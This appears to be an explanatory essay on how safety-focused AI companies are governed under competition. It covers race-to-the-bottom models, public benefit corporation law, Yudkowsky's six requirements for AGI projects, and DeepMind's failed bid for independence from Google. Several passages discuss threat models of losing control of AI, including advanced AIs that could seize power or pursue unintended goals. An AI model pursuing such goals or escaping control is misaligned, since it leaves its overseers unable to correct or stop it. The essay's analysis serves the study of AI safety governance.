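# How AI companies that promise to put safety first are governed under commercial and competitive pressure

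## Why competition makes it hard to put safety first

Several of the companies that build the world's most capable artificial intelligence began by promising to put safety before profit and speed. The best known are OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021. The founders of DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in 2014, were also worried about safety. All three companies now sell products and compete with one another for customers, researchers and computer chips. The safety of AI therefore depends partly on who inside such a company can delay or stop a dangerous system, and on what the company would lose by the delay.

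All three are frontier AI companies, which train models among the most capable in the world. They are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Much of their safety work concerns alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. The economist Gan (2026) warns in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* that as models grow more capable, they become harder to contain and more likely to pursue goals nobody meant to give them. The outcome people fear most is loss of control, when nobody can correct or stop the system any longer.

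A developer's own organisation matters because the people who first see that a model is dangerous usually work for the company that trained it, and that company decides whether to carry on. An alignment technique that needs six more months is useless if management will not wait that long. Some founders concluded that they needed a safety-first project, in which the developers of advanced AI promise to give up speed or profit when safety requires it. They also concluded that a sincere promise would not be enough to keep such a project on course. Google had put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in its 2004 investor prospectus, but, as Ortutay recalls in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the words were not legally binding. There was also a strategic reason to build advanced AI rather than just warn about it, since a careful company can wait if it is far enough ahead of its competitors.

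### Lead time

Suppose a company has a new model ready, and its safety staff want T more months of work before release. The company's lead time over its nearest rival is L months, so it can delay release by up to L months without being overtaken.

Suppose the company's lead, L, is six months and the safety work takes four. The company can do all of the work and still release two months ahead. It loses some revenue and part of its lead, but no rival passes it.

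Suppose the safety work on a new system takes ten months and the company's nearest rival is six months behind. If the company does all the work before releasing, the rival releases first and has the market to itself for four months. If the rival skipped the work, the world gets an unsafe system anyway, and the careful company has lost the position from which it hoped to do some good. To avoid being overtaken, the company can do only six months of the work. If a third developer were only two months behind, the company could do only two.

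If both companies pause for the full ten months, both systems get the safety work and the first company still releases six months ahead of the second. But if the second company cheated and worked through the pause, it would turn its six-month deficit into a four-month lead, so each company needs some way to check on the other.

Whether a side gains by breaking a joint pause depends on how dangerous the two sides think the system is. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, models two sides that can each build or pause. Suppose a joint pause is worth zero, winning with an aligned system is a gain of W, and catastrophe is a loss of D. If the chance of catastrophe is p, a side that builds while the other pauses has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD, which falls below zero once p exceeds W/(W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that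 threshold is 10 percent. Above the threshold, each side prefers to pause if the other pauses, but still prefers to build if the other builds. Both sides will then keep to a pause without the threat of punishment once they trust each other to do so, and the essay treats getting that trust as the hard part.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how, without trust, a company that cuts safety spending improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut too. People seem to behave similarly in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played in pairs and chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed them towards the unsafe choice.

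### The race as a model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gave this argument its standard mathematical form. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

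A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not mind who wins if e = 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e = 1. µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a team can win the race by skimping on safety.

Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices at which no team gains by changing its own choice alone. Start with teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. A team that trims its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by about ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The price is extra risk in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs ε/n. Setting the gain equal to the price gives

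s = µ/(en),

or full safety when µ is at least en.

With µ and enmity (e) both at 1, two teams settle on a safety level (s) of 1/2, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams settle on 1/5, and the chance rises to 80 percent. More teams raise the risk because a team's own recklessness harms it only if it wins, and each team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. Enmity raises the risk by giving each team more reason to prevent a rival's victory. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the risk to zero for two teams and to 60 percent for five.

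Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that more information can increase the risk of disaster. For two teams with full enmity and a µ of 2, their formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows anyone's capability, including its own. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42 percent if both teams know each other's as well. The risk rises because a team has more reason to gamble when it knows it is weak or can see a rival close behind.

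In the fully informed case, it is also possible to calculate how much safety a lead allows. Suppose the leader has safety level s and is ahead of the second team by Δ in capability. To overtake, the second team must lower its own safety below s − Δ. Its payoff would then be at most s − Δ if it won, compared with s(1 − e) if it let the leader win, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is above Δ/e, so the leader can maintain a safety level of up to Δ/e. With a lead of 0.3, that is 0.3 when enmity is at its maximum of 1, and 0.6 when enmity is 0.5.

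These results have exceptions. When teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. When enmity is low and skill matters little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own.

The larger limitation is that the teams choose only once and cannot respond to one another. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that adjust their speed continuously while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If that risk is low enough, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high enough, racing at full speed whatever happens is no longer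 an equilibrium, but pacing, in which the firms keep in step with safety knowledge, is. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria.

In that middle range, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Fudenberg and Koh describe a case where one firm has a small lead. If the rival will also slow down once it catches up, the leader's slowdown produces lasting safety. If the rival will race regardless, the leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing at once, a small difference but enough to make it race.

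Fudenberg and Koh's model also narrows the earlier warning about information. Firms in it can use what they know about each other's progress to hold each other to a pace, whereas teams in the 2013 model could use it only to decide how much to gamble. Frontier companies release AI models often and watch each other closely, so the later model seems more realistic on this point. Long enough secrecy, however, breaks arrangements that would otherwise hold. Suppose a firm can hide its internal progress for six months, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's capability. A firm that secretly exceeds the agreed slower pace gains three months' worth of extra capability before its rival can react. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the firms as one remedy.

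In Gan's illustrative calculation, three racing companies get from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses top human experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. A rule that holds all three to a common pace stretches the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to 6 percent. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from another group's scenario and should not be read as forecasts. The more important result is that a single company slowing down by itself achieves much less than the rule does.

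All of these models leave out a great deal. They assume that safety work only takes time, though it can also improve a product. They assume that everyone agrees on the odds of disaster, though most real disputes are about those odds. They also treat each company as a single player with a single payoff, but real companies have boards that can overrule chief executives, employees who can leave, and investors who can sue. What counts as a company's interest depends partly on whom the law requires its directors to serve.

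### Legal forms and who can enforce them

Directors and trustees owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act for the parties or purpose they serve. In an ordinary corporation, directors owe this duty to the corporation and its stockholders. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, lets directors consider employees or the public to the extent that this advances the stockholders' financial interests, as the law firm Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (2026) explains. Stockholders can sue over a breach. People harmed by the company's products may have other claims, but they cannot enforce this duty.

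A nonprofit has no owners. Its directors serve its stated purpose and may not pay out its surplus to investors. This restriction protects the purpose but makes it very hard to raise billions of dollars. The state's attorney general, and in some states a director, can sue to enforce a charitable purpose, but members of the public generally cannot.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company with duties beyond making money for its stockholders. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires its directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. OpenAI's business, which a nonprofit controls, and Anthropic, where a trust elects directors, are both PBCs.

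The balancing duty is real, but few people can enforce it. Directors owe no duty directly to the people who are supposed to benefit. Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and those suing must together hold at least 2 percent of the shares, which in a private company worth $500 billion is a $10 billion stake. Once a company lists on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough, so far more investors can sue, though they may not care about the mission.

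The sale of Twitter in 2022 shows what a different corporate form might change. Twitter was an ordinary Delaware corporation, and its board accepted Elon Musk's offer of $54.20 a share in cash. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that even directors who thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate would have breached their duties by rejecting a price so far above their advisers' valuation. *The Twitter Board Bears Personal Responsibility for a Bad Outcome*, an essay on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, counters that under elementary Delaware law a board may refuse any offer. Petrucci and Subramanian (2024) accuse the board of "stakeholder amnesia" because it pursued many social goals before the bid and overlooked them after it.

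The disagreement is partly about timing. A board that does not want to sell has wide freedom to refuse. Once a board decides to sell control for cash, Delaware's *Revlon* doctrine requires it to seek the best price reasonably available, and the buyer's character hardly matters.

In July 2026 a Delaware court held for the first time that this price-only standard does not bind the directors of a PBC. The case concerned MPower, which lends to international students and whose directors had approved a rescue deal that could raise two lenders' holdings from about 25 to 85 percent of the company's shares. Holders of more than half the stock had asked for a vote and did not get one. The court dismissed the suit. By law a PBC director's decision stands if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much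 into a ruling on a thinly pleaded complaint. The court also left open whether judges should ask if the directors' balancing was reasonable.

If Twitter had been a public benefit corporation (PBC), its directors would have lost their best legal excuse for accepting the buyout offer. But they could still have accepted it, recorded that they had weighed the public's interest, and probably won in court. Users who objected could have done nothing. The PBC form gives directors who want to protect the public room to do so, but it does little to compel directors who don't.

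### The case that safety pays

Many people in the industry would object that this overstates the conflict between safety and commerce, because customers already pay for safety. A bank will not hand its accounts to a model that ignores instructions or invents figures, and making a model follow instructions is a large part of alignment. Some models of AI races include this commercial incentive. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers who ignore precautions may be found out, and then nobody adopts their product and they earn nothing.

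That works for faults that buyers can see and that hurt the buyers themselves, but much less well when the harm falls on other people or comes years later. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that healthy market competition did nothing to prevent the spread of recommendation algorithms, despite the damage to users and society. Customers can also favor less safe products. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University asked, in Ortutay's report, whether American companies will rethink their guardrails as they face Chinese models that answer almost anything.

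The other half of the argument is that research on the safety of frontier models requires frontier models, chips and salaries, all of which revenue pays for. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives this some support. In their model, firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When there are few enough firms, giving each one more to spend lowers the risk of catastrophe, even though AGI arrives sooner. Past a critical number of firms, extra money raises that risk. By then the firms are racing even though they expect reaching AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda's explanation, in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, is that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

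## A 2017 list of what a safe AGI project would need

A company's legal form determines whom its directors serve, but a safety-first project also needs skilled staff, protection against theft and enough time. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022) attempts to list everything such a project would need. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, and wrote the list in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a "good project" would look like. MIRI's staff tried for years to revise it to their satisfaction, then published it nearly unedited in May 2022, so its judgments of particular companies date from 2017.

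The list describes several levels of performance for each requirement: token, improving, adequate and sometimes excellent. Only adequate or better is good enough.

Yudkowsky thinks the first project to build AGI will probably spend at least a year with a system it cannot yet align well enough to use, even for the single job of stopping others from destroying the world with another AGI. The danger is that during that time, anyone with the code could remove the safety measures, run the system at full power and cause the disaster. The project has to get through this period without a leak, a theft or a reckless order, and without a rival overtaking it.

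### The six requirements

Trustworthy command concerns the people who control the project in law and in practice. A reckless board could undo years of safety work by publishing the code. A project meets the token level if power does not lie with people who reject the whole idea of aligning AGI. In an adequate project, everyone in command, including every board member, understands how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board also accepts that the technical leaders may keep a way to erase the disks in case it suddenly votes to release the AI. An excellent project would also be safe from interference by local authorities, though Yudkowsky could think of no way to move toward this without making things worse. In 2017 OpenAI risked missing even the token level because Elon Musk, who sat on its board until February 2018, had apparently wanted to open-source superhuman AI. Whether OpenAI met that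 level depended on whether Musk could sway a majority.

Research closure is the ability to keep discoveries inside the project. At the token level, researchers can hold back a dangerous result if they accept some harm to their careers. At the adequate level, everyone agrees with the secrecy, and people learn only what their own work requires. The list has no excellent level for closure. Yudkowsky expected that if the key ideas leaked, a rival could build an unalignable AGI with a tenth of the labour. DeepMind already had many tools that it did not share, but it needed to close more of its research.

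The list also demands strong operational security, because closure does not prevent theft. At the token level, the project keeps strangers out of the building. At the adequate level, even a major government could not steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. This requires staff who have passed something like a government security clearance, and code that runs in a guarded room with no outside network connection, not on Amazon's rented servers. Otherwise several states might each steal a copy and fear what the others would do with theirs, and Yudkowsky thought it very likely that at least one of them would then destroy the world. Excellent security would be military grade, but Yudkowsky doubted that any body able to provide it could be trusted to control the project. DeepMind had not yet reached the adequate level.

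A project could avoid all these accidents and still do harm on purpose. Its operators would have to keep others from building dangerous systems, which would give them a veto over almost everything anyone did with AGI. The requirement of commitment to the common good concerns how they would use that veto. Leaders reach the token level if they say vaguely that everyone should benefit and do not openly favour dictatorship. For the adequate level, their long-run aim must be something like "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer. In the short run, they must put avoiding harm ahead of their own clever ideas. The list again has no excellent level. OpenAI and DeepMind both had a long way to go, though Yudkowsky thought this requirement relatively easy to meet in full.

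Yudkowsky considered the alignment mindset the hardest requirement to meet. A company reaches the token level once some of its leaders vaguely realise that an AI will not automatically do what they want, and have hired people who at least pretend to work on the problem. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes a similar practice, "safetywashing", in which an organisation advertises its dedication to safety while very few of its researchers do anything to improve it. For Yudkowsky, an adequate project has a technical lead who can invent fundamentally new safety measures and has the authority to insist on them. It also builds the least capable AGI that will do the job. The danger is that a team patches each fault it notices but misses the one that kills everybody. Yudkowsky put both OpenAI and DeepMind at the very bottom on this requirement, though he rated OpenAI's safety research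 significantly better than DeepMind's.

People who lack this mindset cannot tell who has it, so a rich founder who wants a safe project will usually hire the wrong leaders. Yudkowsky said that in practice a project would have to trust him, his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, or just possibly the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. That makes the requirement nearly useless as a public standard, because outsiders cannot check whether a company meets it.

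Sufficient resources are mainly a matter of lead time. A token project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract more of each, and OpenAI would have qualified if it had been adequate in the other five respects. An adequate project is two years ahead of everyone else, and DeepMind was the obvious candidate. An excellent project is the only one that a large part of the research community thinks good people should join. Yudkowsky adds an "unrealistic" level, a worldwide project with far more computing power than anyone else and ten or more extra years for alignment. He warns against trying to create it because the attempt would probably produce a still more dangerous project under bad command.

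### Whether one strength can offset a weakness

Under the list, a project must meet all six requirements because each blocks a different route to the same disaster. If the chances of meeting each requirement are independent, a project with a 90 percent chance on each has a 53 percent chance of meeting all six. A project with a 99 percent chance on five and a 20 percent chance on the sixth has a 19 percent chance of meeting them all, and perfecting the first five would raise that to only 20 percent.

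The requirements are not independent, and strength in one can sometimes make up for weakness in another. A project with better alignment researchers may need less time, and so a smaller lead. Money can buy guards and private servers. But a two-year lead helps little if a rival can copy the work, and extra resources make a project with bad leaders more dangerous. Money also can't buy the ability to judge research. Yudkowsky thought the US National Security Agency could assemble resources at the "improving" level. A commenter called lc replied that the agency does well at jobs where success is obvious, such as breaking into a router, but that its managers could not tell good AI research from bluster.

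The claim that a project strictly needs every item on the list also assumes that the first serious mistake is fatal. Yudkowsky states that assumption in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. He imagines that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would let people build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. But nobody has that textbook, and people cannot write it by trial and error if the errors kill them. If developers could see their failures, survive them and correct them, a weak score would do damage, but the project could still succeed.

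Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an alignment researcher, considers in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026) whether AI might improve gradually enough for developers to learn as they go. He argues that no safe test resembles a world in which millions of very capable AIs could seize power, just as testing a bomb with a tenth of the yield tells you little about whether the full-size bomb will ignite the atmosphere. One commenter was more hopeful, suggesting that if 99.9 percent of the AIs in a data centre behave well, they might catch the rest, much as people build reliable institutions out of unreliable members. The alignment method would then not have to be perfect, but this would not stop a thief or a reckless board.

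### Secrecy and concentrated power

A commenter, CronoDAS, objected to the secrecy in Yudkowsky's list, arguing that secrets encourage groupthink and that each additional person who understands a plan might notice that it is stupid. AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) argues that secrecy increases the risks of losing control and of a few people ending up with too much power. Secrecy may also fail to keep information from its intended targets. The Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that researchers can quit and take what they have learned to a competitor.

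A project can keep its methods secret without hiding its existence or its standards. Rob Bensinger, who published Yudkowsky's list for MIRI, thought an adequate project should announce itself loudly so people would know where to put their money and effort. A project can also let selected outsiders look inside. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that independent auditors review a company's internal safety arguments and test results, and ask whether its staff actively look for hidden faults. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) also favours using outside experts as critics. None of this requires a company to publish its code. Outside review deals fairly well with groupthink, but an auditor who can only advise cannot hold the people in command accountable.

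The commenter Mitchell Porter criticized that concentration of command, saying that the strategy behind Yudkowsky's list amounted to taking over the world first and deciding later what to do with it. Porter argued that whoever could stop everyone else from building AGI would become "a kind of world government" and would be greatly tempted to use that power for other things. Porter preferred to work out beforehand how to align a superintelligence with humanity's wishes, and to spread the theory so widely that it would not matter who built AGI first.

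Bensinger replied that nobody was likely to finish that theory in time, and that somebody would meanwhile have to stop the next project from killing everyone. Bensinger accepted that this posed serious moral hazards, whether a company or a government was in charge, but thought facing them was better than giving up. The operators could also debate at length with the rest of the world before doing anything ambitious. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Andrew Critch disputes that one actor must do the job. Critch would rather have many people and institutions each do part of it, which takes more coordination but less extreme risk-taking.

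Bensinger's reply does not solve the problem of accountability. The list includes criteria for what the commanders understand and intend, but no way to remove them if they change their minds. Its higher levels also weaken the outside checks. At the improving level, a contract transfers control of the technology from the board to the safety-minded researchers, and at the excellent level no local authority can intervene.

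### What high-reliability engineering asks for

Nuclear power stations, aircraft carriers and electricity grids also have to avoid rare disasters. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) describes five habits that researchers found in the organisations that do this best. These organisations study near misses, and treat a long run without failures as a sign that they are not looking hard enough. They employ people with varied expertise so that someone will question the obvious explanation. A small group always watches what the system is doing. Teams practise responding to surprises. Anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations.

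The first of these habits is close to Yudkowsky's alignment mindset, with the advantage that an outsider can check whether a company investigates its near misses. The two approaches conflict on information and authority. High-reliability organisations spread news of an anomaly widely, because nobody knows in advance who will be able to explain it, whereas closure restricts information to those who need it. According to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), these organisations also centralise goals and culture but leave decisions to people lower down, whereas Yudkowsky's technical lead would hold far more of the power.

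A deeper dispute is whether AGI projects can learn much from older industries. In an editors' note to Yudkowsky's list, Bensinger and Duncan Sabien recall Luigi Cadorna, an Italian general of the First World War who kept ordering frontal assaults on machine guns, and argue that AGI likewise needs a new approach. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the assumption that safety must be "reinvented from scratch" for AI, and cite earlier work by Yudkowsky as an example of it. They see safety as a property of a whole system, including its managers and incentives. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded, for example, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold, but the organisation did not act on that knowledge. The two sides partly agree here, because most of Yudkowsky's requirements also concern the organisation rather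 than the model.

Byrnes explains why some safety practices from other engineering fields do not carry over to AGI. Engineers who build a sensor for a spacecraft know exactly what it should do and in what conditions. They model how it works, then collect enough test data to reveal anything the model has left out. Nobody can write such a specification for an AGI that founds and runs a company, because its value lies in doing things that nobody has thought of. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI had called the rejection of other fields' safety practices one of the "dumbest mistakes" that clever people ever made, and wanted hundreds of pages of specified behaviour. Byrnes thinks a long list of rules would only invite a clever AGI to find loopholes. Byrnes still regards deep understanding and thorough testing as the bare minimum for a system that has to work the first time, and sees no AI company with the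 skill, culture or time to achieve them.

Older industries also put numbers on danger, whereas a project could be adequate on all six of Yudkowsky's requirements without saying how much risk it was accepting on everyone's behalf. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (2025), by a former ExxonMobil engineer, estimates that a well-run American refinery accepts, from any single source, at most about a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of one death. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate of the risk that AI causes human extinction was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording. As the engineer acknowledges, that is a total for the whole field and not an annual figure for one company, but the gap is so large that it would remain after considerable adjustment. Mature industries also state the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after all precautions, and the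 engineer knew of no major AI company that had published one.

### Could a real project meet the list?

Bensinger wrote in 2022 that no existing project was anywhere near adequate on all six requirements. Experience in other fields suggests that good intentions would not close this gap quickly. The essay *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* (2023) describes Genesis Health System, an Iowa company with five hospitals, which reported that reducing its rate of serious accidents took eight years of management effort. It took that long even though hospitals can see their failures and their staff don't want patients to die. Trained people also grow careless. A commenter's wife worked in a high-security virus laboratory where staff had to pass a safety exam after about a month of training, yet they still put off replacing the filters in their protective suits. Kroll and colleagues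 call this kind of drift the "normalization of deviance", a term from the sociologist Diane Vaughan.

A project may not be able to meet the full list, but it can get closer with three kinds of support that it can't produce alone. The first is moral support from its staff and the public. Closure works only if researchers believe in it, and a pause achieves little if they leave to continue the same work for a rival. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* therefore argues that everyone with power in the organisation, including its leading engineers, must be ready to stop. The public also has to trust the project if the project is to hold a veto over a technology that affects everybody.

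Financial support pays for computing power, security and the two-year lead, and keeps the staff employed while the project waits. Political support means that governments at least tolerate the project and preferably help it. A company can hardly keep out foreign intelligence services without government help, and its own government could shut it down or take it over. Governments can also shape a company's habits through regulation. One commenter on the 2023 essay predicted that almost any firm with a strong culture of responsibility would turn out to have regulations it had to answer to. If a government also slowed down the project's rivals, the project could do the same safety work with a shorter lead, as the race models imply.

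Support usually comes with conditions that can make the requirement for trustworthy command harder to meet. Investors may want board seats in return for their money, and a government that guards the servers may want a say in what runs on them.

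## DeepMind's attempt to gain independence from Google

Google's money put DeepMind so far ahead that Yudkowsky, in a 2017 list, treated it as the obvious candidate for a two-year lead. But the purchase also gave Google legal control over DeepMind's research. DeepMind's founders tried to limit that control in the terms of the sale, then spent years seeking independence from Google.

### The 2014 sale and the ethics board

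Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. That summer Hassabis spoke at a conference in San Francisco run by the institute that later became MIRI. *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in The Economist's magazine *1843*, describes the programme as rather messianic, with talks on beating ageing and replacing the human body. Hassabis's talk on neuroscience seemed tame by comparison, according to the article. Peter Thiel, who helped pay for the conference, became an early investor in DeepMind.

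Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for about $600 million. Hassabis no longer had to raise money, and DeepMind's researchers could use Google's computers. As part of the deal, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board. Hassabis said in a 2015 interview that the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's technology.

According to *DeepMind and Google*, a contract signed at the time of the sale gave the ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind might create. Futurism's summary of the article says that Hassabis and the original team, not Google, would control the board. If that is right, Google paid $600 million for DeepMind but let the sellers keep control of what could be its most valuable product.

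The ethics board met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, whose chief executive, Elon Musk, had invested in DeepMind. In January 2016 Hassabis told a press conference, "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," and added that it was an internal board. The Guardian had been asking since the sale who sat on the board, what it discussed and whether it had met at all. Three years after the sale, Hassabis's statement was still the only answer the newspaper had received on the record. There is no public sign that the board ever delayed or blocked a project.

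Even a board with all the powers described in 1843 magazine would have had little to do for years, because its control would have begun only with AGI. Until then, Google could have directed DeepMind's research, budget and products. The two sides could also have disagreed about whether a system counted as AGI, and Google would have had a strong commercial reason to say that it did not.

DeepMind's work in medicine showed how easily a reorganisation could remove a check on the company. DeepMind had appointed a panel of independent reviewers to examine its health projects, which used hospital patients' data. The reviewers were free to criticise DeepMind but had no power to prevent the panel's closure. The panel ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it would take over the health team.

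### The plan to separate

DeepMind's leaders wanted their own legal structure, and the options they proposed to Google included a partial spinout and a legal form used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. The founders argued for the nonprofit form on the grounds that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build.

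In a partial spinout, Google would have remained a shareholder, probably with a say in large decisions. If DeepMind had become a nonprofit instead, its own directors would have controlled its most advanced systems. But they would still have needed somebody to pay for the computers, and Google could have pressured them by threatening to withdraw funding.

After years of talks, DeepMind told its staff in April 2021 that Google had ended the negotiations without granting independence. Google's objection was largely financial. According to The Verge, it told DeepMind that a nonprofit structure made no sense after all the money Google had put in. In 2019 alone, DeepMind lost £477 million, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, wrote off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

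Alphabet's directors also had a legal reason to refuse, because Alphabet was an ordinary Delaware corporation, not a public benefit corporation. They would have struggled to justify to stockholders giving up control of one of the world's best AI laboratories while still funding it. They could have argued that independence would keep the researchers from leaving or protect Alphabet from blame for a disaster, but either benefit would have had to outweigh the loss of a very valuable asset.

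The founders' plan was also not obviously safer. An AGI controlled by a board of DeepMind's own people, whose names the public did not know, would have raised the accountability problem that Mitchell Porter saw in Yudkowsky's list. Alphabet at least had to answer to regulators, courts and the stock market. The founders could reply that these would mostly push Alphabet to make money, while a nonprofit's directors would have a duty to put its purpose first.

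By the time of the talks, the founders had little to bargain with. In 2014 they could have refused to sell, and Google accepted their conditions. After the sale they could threaten to resign, but Google would have kept the company, its code and most of its staff. When the talks ended, DeepMind's work came under review by a different ethics board, made up mostly of Google executives.

### ChatGPT and the merger with Google Brain

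For most of its first decade DeepMind could work on Go and protein folding without selling much to anyone outside Alphabet. This changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google declared a "code red" because it feared for its search business, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*. DeepMind's funding was not in danger, but its parent now needed the laboratory's help to defend that business.

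In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and Alphabet, said the combination would "significantly accelerate our progress in AI". In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis also promised to develop the more capable systems "more safely and responsibly". Alphabet had previously reported DeepMind's results under "Other Bets", its collection of speculative businesses. Fortune (2023) reported that Alphabet now counted the laboratory among its corporate costs.

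The merger also expanded Hassabis's influence by putting him in charge of nearly all of Google's frontier AI research, including work that an independent DeepMind could not have done. A founder who worried about losing control might reasonably prefer that to running a smaller nonprofit while Google Brain advanced without him. But it made him responsible for Google's products and their deadlines. In 2024 PYMNTS's *Google Reportedly Moving DeepMind From Research to AI Products* relayed a Bloomberg report that the pressure was tiring some staff. Hassabis described the launch of generative AI products as "an interesting learning curve for all of us".

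The strategy worked for a time. Google's Gemini 3 model beat its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared a code red of its own. But in 2026 Google fell behind again, especially in coding, and missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro. One engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks for a long time "because it is a race". The engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritise coding and did not mention any decision to wait for more safety work. Google has since released Gemini 4 and again has one of the strongest public models.

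### Who approves a model now

Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves the release of its models, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). The forum is the body closest to being able to block a release, since a power to approve implies a power to refuse. Other groups review the applications that Google builds on the models.

The Responsibility and Safety Council has a wider remit. It assesses research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, and advises the teams involved. According to Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety*, the council's chairs in March 2026 were Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, and Helen King, its vice president for responsibility. Legg, the co-founder, led a separate AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from future systems. The reviewers also have a safety framework, a policy that links dangerous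 capabilities to required safeguards.

The AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board, sits above the laboratory. But it only offers "perspectives and recommendations" to the board and management, so its members are in effect advising themselves and their colleagues.

The chain of command determines who can overrule these bodies. The head of Google DeepMind reports to Pichai, and Pichai answers to Alphabet's board. If the Launch Review forum refused a model that Pichai wanted released, its members would be resisting their own chief executive. Google gave the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, early access to Gemini 3 for testing, and obtained assessments from independent evaluators such as Apollo Research. But Google itself decided that the model was safe to deploy.

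Internal review may work well when management agrees with the reviewers. They can see unfinished models and talk to the engineers, and a chief executive who wants to avoid a scandal has reason to listen to them. But the founders originally feared what would happen if a system was dangerous to the public and very valuable to the company. Google DeepMind has no equivalent of the independent control they asked for to handle that situation.

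### The 2026 reorganisation

On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily control of the laboratory to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over and now reports to Pichai, as Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, and did not receive the title of chief executive. Hassabis was no longer running the laboratory when he backed a call for an industry slowdown in September.

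Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to California and that the laboratory was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step" in a gradual trend. Google disputed this, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Both accounts can be true, because scientists who are free to choose their questions and methods still cannot withhold the finished system from the company that owns it.

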